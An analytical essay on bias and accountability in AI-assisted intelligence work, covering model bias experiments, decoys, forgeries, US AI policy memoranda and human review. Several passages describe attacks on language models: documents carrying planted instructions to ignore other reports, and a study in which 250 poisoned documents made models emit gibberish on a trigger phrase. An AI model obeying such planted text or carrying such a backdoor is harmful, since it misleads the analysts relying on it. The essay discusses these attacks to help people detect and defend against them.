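An experiment can test for bias without a correct answer by changing one detail and holding everything else constant. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score two policies from 0 to 100: a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. He varied only which government supported the policy. He then repeated the experiment and asked for a short justification with each score.

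| Model | US | China | Russia | US, with reasons | China, with reasons | Russia, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 82.2 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 | 85.0 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

Three models rated the same policy lower when China or Russia supported it. DeepSeek, the one Chinese model, did so only when it had to give reasons. An analyst who asks for a justification to make an answer more transparent may therefore get a different answer.

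Chupilkin ran each combination only ten times. He accepts that a sponsor's identity can matter, since other countries might reasonably hesitate to share data through a Russian system. But he objects that the model includes this judgement unprompted and doesn't disclose how much weight the judgement received.

In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had models from the same four companies vote on 5,555 UN General Assembly resolutions, judging the text without representing any country. All four came out farthest from the United States, so the earlier results may not mean that the models simply favour the West. On his main measure, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were closest to Russia among the five permanent members of the Security Council. On a simpler measure of agreement, they were closest to China.

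GPT-5 supported 97 per cent of the Assembly's resolutions. One explanation is that the resolutions often state principles, such as a right to food, that a model can endorse without considering a government's legal or strategic objections. Together, the two experiments give little support to a single label such as "pro-Western", so an agency has to test a model on the kind of question its analysts ask.

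An analyst can run a small version of the endorsement test by giving the model the same facts with the countries' names exchanged or removed. If the model calls a troop movement "defensive" for one country and "preparation for attack" for another, she should ask what evidence justifies the difference. The difference may be justified, for example by a history of invasions, but the assessment should then include that evidence.

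### Less-used languages and shared models

The language a question is asked in can also change the answer. In Bladon and Bent's test, the French model Mistral favoured France when prompted in French and disfavoured it when prompted in English, although it rarely gave a usable answer to the English prompts. Chinese prompts had no consistent effect across the seven models.

More generally, models learn from far more text in some languages than in others. In *MEGA* (2023), Ahuja and colleagues tested language models in 70 languages and found them much weaker in those with little online text, particularly those not written in Latin script. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but an agency can't assume they have closed it for the dialect it intercepts.

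Such a weakness can reinforce itself by skewing later collection. Suppose two groups each send 100 threatening messages, and the software transcribes the key words correctly in 90 of the first group's messages and 50 of the second's. A search for those words then finds 90 threats from the first group and only 50 from the second. Because the second group appears less threatening, the agency may assign it fewer linguists, the people who could discover the error.

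Another kind of bias is visible only across a whole office, when its analysts all rely on the same model. Suppose five analysts work independently, and each has a 30 per cent chance of overlooking the correct hypothesis. The chance that all five overlook it is about 0.2 per cent (0.3 to the power of 5). If they all rely on one model with a 20 per cent chance of overlooking it, each analyst does better, but the chance that all five overlook it rises to 20 per cent. Real analysts share training and sources, so their errors are never fully independent and the actual difference is smaller.

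Doshi and Hauser (2024) found a similar pattern among writers in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*. Readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had used AI ideas, but those stories resembled one another more. A manager who reviews one assessment at a time won't notice if analysts' hypotheses are becoming more alike. She would have to compare the hypotheses in many assessments, or have some analysts work without the model.

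### Following advice that fits a stereotype

An analyst can introduce bias at the last stage by choosing which outputs to believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, they describe Dutch experiments in which people used a prediction to help make a personnel decision about teachers. In one study, the 904 participants were more likely to follow the prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert.

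The effect did not appear when the researchers repeated the study with 1,345 civil servants, the group closest to analysts. The researchers suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused families of benefit fraud. That explanation is plausible but untested. The experiments show that selective adherence can happen, but not that it is common among professionals.

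An agency could check its own logs for bias in how analysts treat alerts. If a detector is equally reliable in two countries but analysts accept 90 per cent of its alerts about a rival and 60 per cent of those about a friendly state, they are applying different standards. The agency would miss this if it checked only the alerts they accepted.

### Decoys, forgeries and poisoned data

Random testing gives little protection against an adversary, who looks for the cases in which a system fails and then produces more of them.

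Decoys exploit the features a detector relies on. A good dummy launcher has the outline of a real one, so it may get the same high score. If the software flags 90 per cent of real launchers and 90 per cent of dummies, an analyst can't use an alert to tell them apart. At a base where a third of the launcher-shaped objects are dummies, a third of the alerts will be for dummies. Camouflage instead hides or changes features so that the score falls.

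To tell a decoy launcher from a real one, an imagery analyst can look for signs that the decoy's makers would have had to fake separately. A working launcher leaves tracks, needs fuel and crews, and gives off heat when its engine runs. She should be suspicious of one that never moves, or that stands in the open while everything else at the base is under cover.

**Fabricated documents and images** can mislead a language model through repetition. If a forged order appears on twenty websites, the model may report that multiple sources confirm it. A document may also contain text meant for the model, such as an instruction to ignore other reports. An analyst can trace the copies back to the earliest one and look for mistakes they share, an author with no history, or an image whose original no one has. An image that looks authentic may still be fake, because image generators no longer reliably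 leave visible flaws.

Researchers disagree about how strongly planted material affects public chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network called Pravda in about a third of its tests. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found such claims in only 5 per cent of answers and concluded that chatbots cited the network mainly when few reliable sources covered the subject. That is only partly reassuring for intelligence work, because analysts often ask about obscure places and units.

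**Poisoned data** changes the model or the database it searches. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 malicious documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number needed hardly changed as models and their training sets grew. Making a model give subtly false answers may be harder, and the largest model they tested was much smaller than today's leading ones.

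An analyst is unlikely to detect poisoned training data from one answer, because the model may behave normally until the trigger appears. She might notice that it fails repeatedly on one unit or phrase, or that a second model trained on different data disagrees with it only on that subject. Finding the cause requires engineers with access to the training data and earlier versions of the model.

### The intrusion into an open-source analysis system

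The intrusion into the CIA and ODNI's open-source system, disclosed in November 2026, raises the possibility of tampering. Unnamed sources told Volz, Pager and Barnes of the New York Times (*US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*) that the breach had exposed unclassified information but had not jeopardised classified material. The sources did not say whether investigators knew who was responsible.

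Later accounts add details that are less certain. Tehran Times' *CIA and two other spy agencies hacked, unclassified data exposed*, apparently a reprint of an updated Times report, adds the NGA to the victims. It also reports that some of the unnamed sources believe the hackers used an AI tool called Artex. IBTimes UK relays a CNN report that early signs suggested the hack came from China, though it was unclear whether the Chinese government was involved. No official finding has identified the source of the hack.

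None of these accounts mentions that the intruders altered any data, so the reporting is evidence of a leak but does not establish poisoning. An agency in this position would still want to compare its stored records with backups or the original web pages, because an intruder who can change a collection of public posts can influence every summary made from it.

The coverage also shows how repeated reports can be mistaken for independent confirmation. Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI*, an entry in an online register, lists two articles as its sources, one citing the New York Times and the other relaying Nextgov. A language model given all these pages could count five or six confirmations of the Artex claim, but an analyst who traced them would find two newsrooms, whose unnamed sources may be the same people.

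### Pressure for a welcome answer

Leaders can also distort an assessment by punishing people who disagree with them. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching US intelligence officers to keep quiet. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council. The council had recently contradicted the president by concluding that Venezuela's government was probably not directing a criminal gang. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics said the dismissals politicised it.

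Software gives a manager new ways to get the answer a leader wants. The manager can leave out awkward reports, change the model's instructions or rerun the model until it gives that answer. If a model gives the welcome answer in 20 per cent of runs, ten runs have an 89 per cent chance of producing it at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The manager can then present that answer as neutral machine output. Even a rule meant to prevent bias, such as the presidential ban on ideological bias in AI that federal agencies buy, gives someone the power to decide which answers are biased.

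A reviewer can detect this only if the agency keeps every prompt and every answer, including discarded ones. The clearest warning sign is a change to the prompt, the documents or the model soon after an unwelcome result. These records won't help much if the reviewer fears losing her job for mentioning what they contain.

### Can software reduce analysts' own biases?

Software has some advantages against the biases that Heuer described in human analysts. It has no career to protect, and it can apply the same rule to the first report of the day and the last. It can also suggest hypotheses that a tired analyst hasn't considered. Even a simple rule can help. Mandel and Barnes used a table of corrections to improve the forecasts of underconfident Canadian analysts.

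The best argument for software is that outsiders can test it. Chupilkin could give a model the same policy many times with a different sponsor each time, but a human analyst would notice the repetition by the second attempt. Once engineers have measured a bias, they may be able to correct it for every user at once.

An uncorrected bias in a model reaches every user at once, whereas the prejudices of several analysts may partly cancel out. Models are also less consistent than they appear. Asking DeepSeek for reasons lowered its average score for Russian-backed policies by 33 points. A model that agrees with the view in the prompt strengthens the analyst's bias. Software is most likely to help when the agency has tested it on similar questions and the analyst has recorded her own judgement before seeing the output.

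### What a reviewer can and cannot correct

Blanchard and Taddeo recommend that analysts have access to the relevant data and enough technical skill to check it for bias, and that people from varied backgrounds do the checking. This would help analysts recognise a problem such as the EMBERS word list, but would not give them the power to fix it.

| Where the bias enters | What a reviewer can do | What needs other people |
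|---|---|---|
| Collection | State the gap and lower her confidence | Collect in neglected places |
| Labels | Reject wrong labels she can recognise | Relabel the data and retrain |
| The model's goal | Use the output only for the job it suits | Choose a new goal and retrain |
| The question | Reword it, exchange the names, ask in another language | Usually nothing |
| The analyst's choice of outputs | Apply one standard to welcome and unwelcome results | Logs that show her pattern of choices |
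| Enemy deception | Trace the source and seek evidence of another kind | Clean the data, restore or retrain the model |

Rewording a question can reveal a preference that post-training created, but it leaves the preference in the model for the next user. If Bladon and Bent's result holds for larger models, developers might be able to remove it by repeating post-training, without retraining the model from scratch.

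Bias that enters during collection is the hardest for a reviewer to correct. Suppose an agency records 80 incidents in one region and 20 in another. If the reviewer learns that it detects 80 per cent of incidents in the first region and 20 per cent in the second, she can correct both totals to 100. But she still will not know who carried out the 80 incidents the agency missed in the second region, or why.

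## Who answers for a machine-assisted assessment, and what must its readers be told?

A reviewer who notices that a detector does badly in snow usually can't retrain it, and the engineers who can may never see the assessments that rely on it. If one of those assessments is wrong, the analyst whose name is on it may have had no way of knowing about the fault.

### From the vendor to the decision-maker

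Suppose the long vehicle at the garrison was a crane, but the detector labelled it a launcher. The all-source analyst wrote that the brigade was likely preparing a test, a reviewer approved the assessment, and a minister publicly accused the neighbouring government. Several people could have prevented the mistake, but they had different information and could change different things.

| Who | What they can know | What they can correct |
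|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Which images trained the model and where it is known to fail | The model |
| Testing office | Error rates in the conditions it tested | The threshold and the list of approved uses |
| Analyst | The other reporting, and how far the judgement depends on the alert | The wording, the likelihood and the confidence level |
| Reviewer | Whether the sources support the draft | Whether the draft goes out |
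| Agency head | Which tools the agency uses and how often they have failed | Staffing, deadlines and contracts |
| Decision-maker | What a mistake would cost | Whether to act, wait or ask for more evidence |

The vendor knows the model best but may know little about how it is used, because the agency's images and questions are secret. If the vendor's engineers discover a weakness after delivery, the warning has to reach the analyst. Collins reports that the CIA has set up an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact for companies, but the agency would still have to pass a warning from that office to the analyst.

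A testing office finds only the weaknesses it looks for, and it may stop looking once the tool is in use. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and some of these ten were at an early stage, so the results can't be generalized to the whole department.

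An agency head can't check every vehicle but decides how many people do the checking. In 2023, the Pentagon division that helps teach staff about its responsible AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and GAO reported that the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

The decision-maker is often the only person who knows what the assessment will be used for. A 50 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher may justify moving a ship out of range, but it is poor grounds for an airstrike or a public accusation.

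Blame doesn't necessarily follow this division of knowledge and power. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. In Elish's cases, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. An analyst who approves a machine's draft is in a similar position, because hers is the last judgement before publication and the easiest to find.

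A fairer inquiry would ask what each person knew, what they should have found out and what they could have changed. If the analyst ignored a warning about snow, she should answer for the mistake. If the testing office approved the detector for winter use without testing it in winter, that office bears most of the responsibility. If nobody had the job of passing the warning on, the agency head should answer for that, even if everyone below did their work competently.

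### The American rules from 2020 to 2024

In July 2020 ODNI published its *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*. The six principles ask agencies to:

1. respect the law and act with integrity;
2. be transparent and accountable;
3. be objective and equitable;
4. keep people at the centre of development and use;
5. make systems secure and resilient;
6. draw on science and technology.

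A companion framework turned the principles into questions for the people who buy, build and use a system. These include who is accountable for the training data, the model and its outputs, which version is in use, and when a person has to exercise judgement. ODNI presented the framework as a guide rather than a checklist, so an agency could answer the questions poorly without breaking a rule.

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. Its accompanying framework divided risky uses of AI into prohibited and "high-impact" uses. One prohibition barred agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless it carried a warning that made this clear to readers.

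A use of AI was high-impact if the output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously affect matters such as national security or human rights. Classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist was one such use. For high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, have people outside the development team evaluate it, and keep monitoring it. They also had to train the operators and provide human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these minimum practices but had to give written reasons.

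### What NSPM-11 changed

President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinds the older memorandum's "associated guidance". The new memorandum doesn't mention the 2020 principles, so their status is unclear.

The new text's testing requirement is broad: "rigorous security and functionality measures, including testing, evaluation, validation, and verification, shall be implemented". Agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Robustness covers performance outside a system's intended conditions, which would include a detector trained on summer images being used in snow. Controllability includes the ability to monitor results and take corrective action. But the memorandum sets no acceptable error rate and doesn't require an evaluator who is independent of the developers.

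It provides that "Commanders, directors, and heads of agencies shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting, at every level of command, obligations concerning civil liberties, privacy, censorship, ideological bias and surveillance. A lawful assessment that mistakes a crane for a launcher breaches none of these obligations. Responsibility for its accuracy still comes from the tradecraft standards in ICD 203.

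The memorandum forbids agencies to develop or use AI "to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". It defines robustness and steerability but not ideological bias. A model that gives more warlike advice to Washington than to Beijing might count as ideologically biased or merely inaccurate. The distinction could matter to a vendor, because agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

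| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | A list, including analysis based solely on AI without a warning | Censorship, embedding ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Testing | Detailed minimum practices for high-impact uses | A general duty for all AI that agencies adopt, with methods to follow |
| Human review | Required for high-impact uses | No specific duty |
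| Bias | Unlawful discrimination and other harmful bias | Ideological bias, undefined |
| Control over vendors | Mostly left to later guidance on buying AI | No disabling or material change of an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval |

The last row could help analysts. If a model changes without notice, last month's test may no longer be valid, and the new clause should at least ensure that someone in government knows about a major change. The clause also limits what a vendor can do alone. A company with the clause in its contract can tell the agency about a dangerous fault, but it can't switch the system off on its own.

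### The arguments for and against the new memorandum

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that NSM-25 burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left forces dependent on single vendors. It promises intelligence staff the most advanced systems from several companies, with responsibility running from the public through the president to the people using the tools. The fact sheet gives no example of a useful system that NSM-25 delayed, so outsiders can't judge how much harm the old rules did. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* presents an advocacy group's favourable view, citing the updated military policies and the plans to recruit technical staff.

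Two specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, take a more qualified view. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, write separately. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government is adapting to its dependence on technology it can't build itself. Under Biden, he explains, frontier models went for voluntary testing to a civilian standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The new approach makes assurance a condition of the contract and has the security agencies develop their own tests. (NSM-25 had also given the NSA some classified testing of cyber risks, so the break is less clean than this suggests.)

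Nguyen's main reservation is about who sets the limits on use. The Pentagon wanted to use the AI company Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes." It designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using the model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. NSPM-11 prohibits unlawful surveillance but leaves open whether a company, the executive, a court or Congress decides where lawful surveillance ends. Nguyen wants Congress to put the main limits into law.

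Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft-identification experiment with Kahn, sees more continuity than change. People in both parties have long wanted a human chain of command to answer for military AI, and Biden's memorandum took that position too. He has more doubts about how the accountability rule will be implemented than about how it is worded, because it depends on officials respecting the institutions that check them.

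*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to rights but has no replacement for the old list of prohibited and high-impact uses. EPIC also objects to the phrase "American citizens" in the passages on privacy, since many of the protections cover noncitizens in the United States too. An official who relied on the memorandum alone could misunderstand whom the rules protect, though the wording can't remove legal rights and the memorandum requires agencies to carry it out consistently with the law.

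Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". EPIC's complaint about the missing framework is the most concrete for readers of intelligence. Horowitz may be right that the broad idea of accountability survived, but the public text no longer contains a specific prohibition on unlabelled machine-made analysis.

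### What has followed since June 2026

NSPM-11 left many details to later documents. A policy for governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex were due by 3 September. The Pentagon, the NSA and ODNI had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods for review. Neither the governance policy nor the testing methods appear to be public, although agencies may be using classified versions. The governance policy could restore some of what EPIC says has been lost, because the White House wants it to match civilian AI rules as closely as possible, and those rules still have a high-impact category.

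Individual departments have also changed their own rules. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security revised a directive that also covers its intelligence staff. The revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including prohibitions, if the exception is documented and consistent with the law and governmentwide policy. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* doesn't link the revision to NSPM-11.

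The revision also changes when a person must oversee the software. The old version required oversight of AI that affected safety or rights, or that the department used for significant or final decisions. The new one requires it when AI use is high-impact, meaning that its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects. An intelligence assessment may influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. If three officials each treat a machine's score as one factor among several, the score could affect all their decisions without triggering the requirement.

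A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September sets stricter rules for another kind of machine-written text, software code. It treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and keeps developers fully accountable for it, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical for security or safety, and teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used.

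An agency could apply the same rule to a machine-written assessment by treating the draft as an unverified report and requiring a named analyst to approve each main judgement. The comparison has limits, because a developer can also test code by running it.

Congress is considering further rules. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was ready on 20 May, two weeks before NSPM-11. It includes measures for transparency and accountability in the agencies' use of AI, including in decisions that could kill people, according to *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly. The House committee's bill would create a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community and give its inspector general new powers, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in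 House intel bill* (2026). The chief AI officer could give analysts one place to report faults, and an inspector general can investigate when nobody inside an agency wants to report them.

### Review bodies in Britain, the Netherlands and Canada

Britain assigns oversight of surveillance and of analysis to separate offices. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how the intelligence agencies use surveillance powers, with the help of inspectors and a panel of technology advisers. Judicial commissioners must approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect, and they consider whether the intrusion is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment sets the standards for analysis. If an assessment uses lawfully collected data but an unreliable detector, it is mainly a matter for the Professional Head, who doesn't have a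 judge's powers.

Automated analysis makes the privacy question harder, because a rule that adds a human reviewer to protect accuracy can reduce privacy. In *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) proposed factors for judging how far a program intrudes, including the data it uses, the results it produces and whether a person inspects them. Inspection may catch an error, but it also means that an official reads someone's private messages.

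Under the Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, the services may not take measures against a person solely because of the results of automated data analysis. One committee, the TIB, checks the use of the most intrusive powers in advance, and another, the CTIVD, reviews the services' work afterwards. In 2022 the CTIVD used its access inside the services, which outside researchers lack, to examine tools that automatically search and combine open sources. It concluded that the law provided too few safeguards for these tools, because "open" data can include huge collections of personal details.

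Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which can follow an activity across departments, published a review in 2022 of how the border agency selects air passengers for closer attention. Software compares passengers' details with scenarios that officials have written, and officers then assess the people it picks out. The reviewers found that the border agency couldn't consistently justify the indicators it relied on and kept poor records. They could not rule out discrimination in some cases because the records were missing.

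The Canadian case concerns border checks rather than finished intelligence, but the same thing could happen to an analyst. If she can't say why "travels at night" belongs in a risk score, her approval of the score adds little.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates them. If a company sells an image-recognition tool to both an intelligence service and a police force, the Act covers only the police force's use of it for ordinary law enforcement. A Dutch intelligence analyst therefore depends on national law and the national committees, even when she uses a product that the Act regulates in other uses.

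### Does a required human review amount to a real one?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He found little evidence that people can do what the policies require.

Green's larger objection is that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. An agency may adopt a faulty system because a human reviewer seems to make it safe, and then blame the reviewer when the system fails. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show, before adopting a system, why the task needs an algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

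His criticism applies to the word "solely" in several of these rules. NSM-25 required a warning on analysis based solely on AI, Dutch law forbids measures based solely on automated analysis, and Homeland Security still forbids officials to rely solely on AI for arrests and searches. Such rules may not apply when a person approves every output after a brief glance, although a strict court or inspector might disagree.

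Part of Green's remedy is difficult for intelligence agencies, because publishing a detector's weaknesses would tell the adversary how to hide a launcher. Cleared inspectors or a parliamentary committee could examine the evidence on the public's behalf. Green's case against human oversight is also weaker where an analyst has information that the software lacks, for example if she knows that the brigade borrowed a crane last week.

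The most serious allegations of token review come from Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army approved the system for broad use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found it right about 90 per cent of the time.

Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name. One person working at that rate could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At 20 minutes each, the work would take more than 1,500 shifts. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would have been wrongly marked. Often the only check the officers described was confirming that the target was a man, which could not have distinguished a militant from a male teacher. These totals depend on the officers' figures,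 and the 90 per cent accuracy figure also depends on how the staff who checked the sample decided who was a militant.

The Israeli military rejected this account, denying that it used AI to identify militants and saying that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Both sides could be right about the examinations, since officers under pressure may not carry out what the rules require. Records of how long officers spent on each name, and how many they rejected, could help settle the question, but the military hasn't published any.

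A reviewer needs enough time to check the evidence. If checking an output takes four minutes, she can check 120 in an eight-hour day without breaks. If her manager sends her 600, she has 48 seconds for each. The agency can hire four more reviewers, send her only the most important outputs, or accept that most will go unchecked. If it accepts that, it shouldn't describe the unchecked outputs as reviewed.

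She also needs information that the draft doesn't contain, including the original source, the tool's error rate in similar conditions and any known faults. An approval screen that shows only the machine's answer and a button encourages her to trust the answer.

Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to reject an alert, and rejecting it must not be much harder or riskier for her than approving it. If she can approve an alert with one click but must write a page and call a supervisor to reject it, the procedure favours approval. She may also lean towards approval if her managers count rejected alerts as delays, because that could hurt her career. Agencies can check their logs for signs that reviewers approve too readily. If a test shows that 10 per cent of a tool's alerts are wrong and a reviewer has rejected two out of 500, she has caught at most two of about 50 errors. A high rejection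 rate doesn't prove that the review is good, since the reviewer may be rejecting correct alerts.

### What British decision-makers wanted to know

In their 2024 study for British intelligence, Hughes and colleagues also asked how analysts should explain machine-assisted work to ministers and senior officials. Their seven months of research combined a literature review, interviews and focus groups with the election security exercise. The exercise shows directly how such readers react, but 16 people discussing fictitious results can't show what they would do in a crisis.

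The officials generally trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to explain why. They might accept that a program had detected a network of fake accounts but doubt its finding that a foreign government had set them up to change an election result. This distinction is sensible because other evidence can often confirm an event more easily than a motive. The officials' technical knowledge varied widely, and many participants thought decision-makers needed a basic understanding of AI before making an important decision that depended on it.

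Hughes and colleagues concluded that the organisation producing an assessment remains responsible for evaluating technical measures such as accuracy and error rates. The analyst must then take the limitations into account when making her judgement. A minister shouldn't have to work out how a recall figure affects the meaning of "likely".

Their main recommendations were:

- The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment should provide standard terms for AI's limitations, and guidance on when an assessment must mention AI at all.
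- The assessment itself should be clear to a reader without technical training, with details of the system's performance available on request.
- Analysts and decision-makers should both receive training, and officials should be able to get a short expert briefing before a high-stakes meeting.
- A formal accreditation programme should check AI systems used for analysis against minimum standards, including security, robustness and a record of known biases.

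"AI-enabled" could mean that AI translated a source or that it made the main judgement. Standard terms would help readers tell the difference, but they could also suggest more precision than they provide, because many readers still interpret even "likely" in their own way. Accreditation has a related weakness, because a minister can learn from a certificate that a system passed some test, but that test may not have covered the conditions in a new image, such as those around a photographed vehicle.

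### What a label should contain

The simplest way to inform readers is to label a product "AI-generated". *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested such labels on news headlines with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label lowered accuracy ratings whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them. Many participants assumed the label meant AI had written the whole headline without supervision.

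Ministers reading assessments differ from members of the public reading headlines, but the result suggests that a bare label lowers trust without helping readers tell good material from bad. Readers may also stop noticing the label once software has transcribed, translated or ranked almost every report, because every page could then carry it.

A label is more useful if it describes what the machine did and what depends on it. The note under the brigade assessment might read:

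> Software first marked the vehicle. About half of its alerts at garrisons have proved right, and nobody has tested the software in snow. An imagery analyst examined the picture without seeing the software's label and could not rule out that the vehicle was a crane. Without this image, we would still expect an exercise, but we would have no evidence that a launcher will take part.

The last sentence helps the minister most, because it connects the machine's possible error to her decision. It also suggests that an assessment should tell readers in the main text if its judgement would change without the machine's output. Otherwise, a line in the sourcing notes is probably enough.

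The note explaining a judgement's limitations has to stay attached to it. An assistant may copy only the headline judgement into a briefing slide and shorten "probable launcher" to "launcher". Agencies could write the limitation into the judgement itself, so that anyone who quotes the sentence includes it. The full provenance record can stay with the reviewer.

Products that no person has checked need the clearest warning. NGA already sends commanders some imagery products without human involvement, the kind of report that the NSM-25 prohibition covered. ICD 203 and ODNI's newer citation standard still bind analysts, but they are hard to apply to a product that reaches the commander without going through an analyst.

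### Leaders who ask the model themselves

A label on an assessment doesn't help a reader who never opens it. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. After critics objected, his spokesman said he did not give them security-sensitive information. Leaving out secrets reduces the risk, but a series of questions from a head of government can still reveal what he is worried about.

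Leaders bypassed their analysts long before chatbots existed. In 1940 Winston Churchill insisted on seeing original decrypts of German messages as well as his staff's summaries. A decrypt looks like raw material, and readers who see its gaps and obscure names are reminded to ask someone about them. But a language model's answer looks like a finished assessment, even if no analyst has weighed the sources and no reviewer has read it.

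A minister has good reasons to want such a tool. It lets her ask a follow-up question at midnight, request a simpler explanation without embarrassment and hear an argument her officials would hesitate to make. She may also suspect, sometimes correctly, that analysts are protecting an earlier judgement. For background, such as how a missile brigade is organised, a well-sourced model may serve her as well as a busy official would.

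The danger is greater when a minister asks the model for a judgement. If she types "why is the brigade preparing a test launch?", the model may supply reasons without questioning whether the brigade is preparing one. An experienced briefer would tell her that the evidence points to an exercise, and might ask what decision she is considering or mention that a colleague disagrees. ICD 203 and its British equivalent apply to the agencies' analysts, so they don't require a minister to record her prompt or consider a rival explanation.

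An agency could offer a safer chatbot that answers only from finished assessments, repeats their likelihood and confidence levels exactly, and links to the text. When no assessment covers a question, the chatbot would forward it to a duty analyst instead of answering. Analysts could then see which questions their work had not addressed. Some leaders would avoid the tool because they would not want officials to have a record of their questions, and they would still have a public chatbot on their phones.

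If a minister acts on a model's answer that no analyst has seen, there is no author or reviewer to question afterwards, and she answers for acting without advice. If her intelligence agency supplied the tool, the agency's head must explain what the tool was approved to do and whether anyone told the minister its limits.
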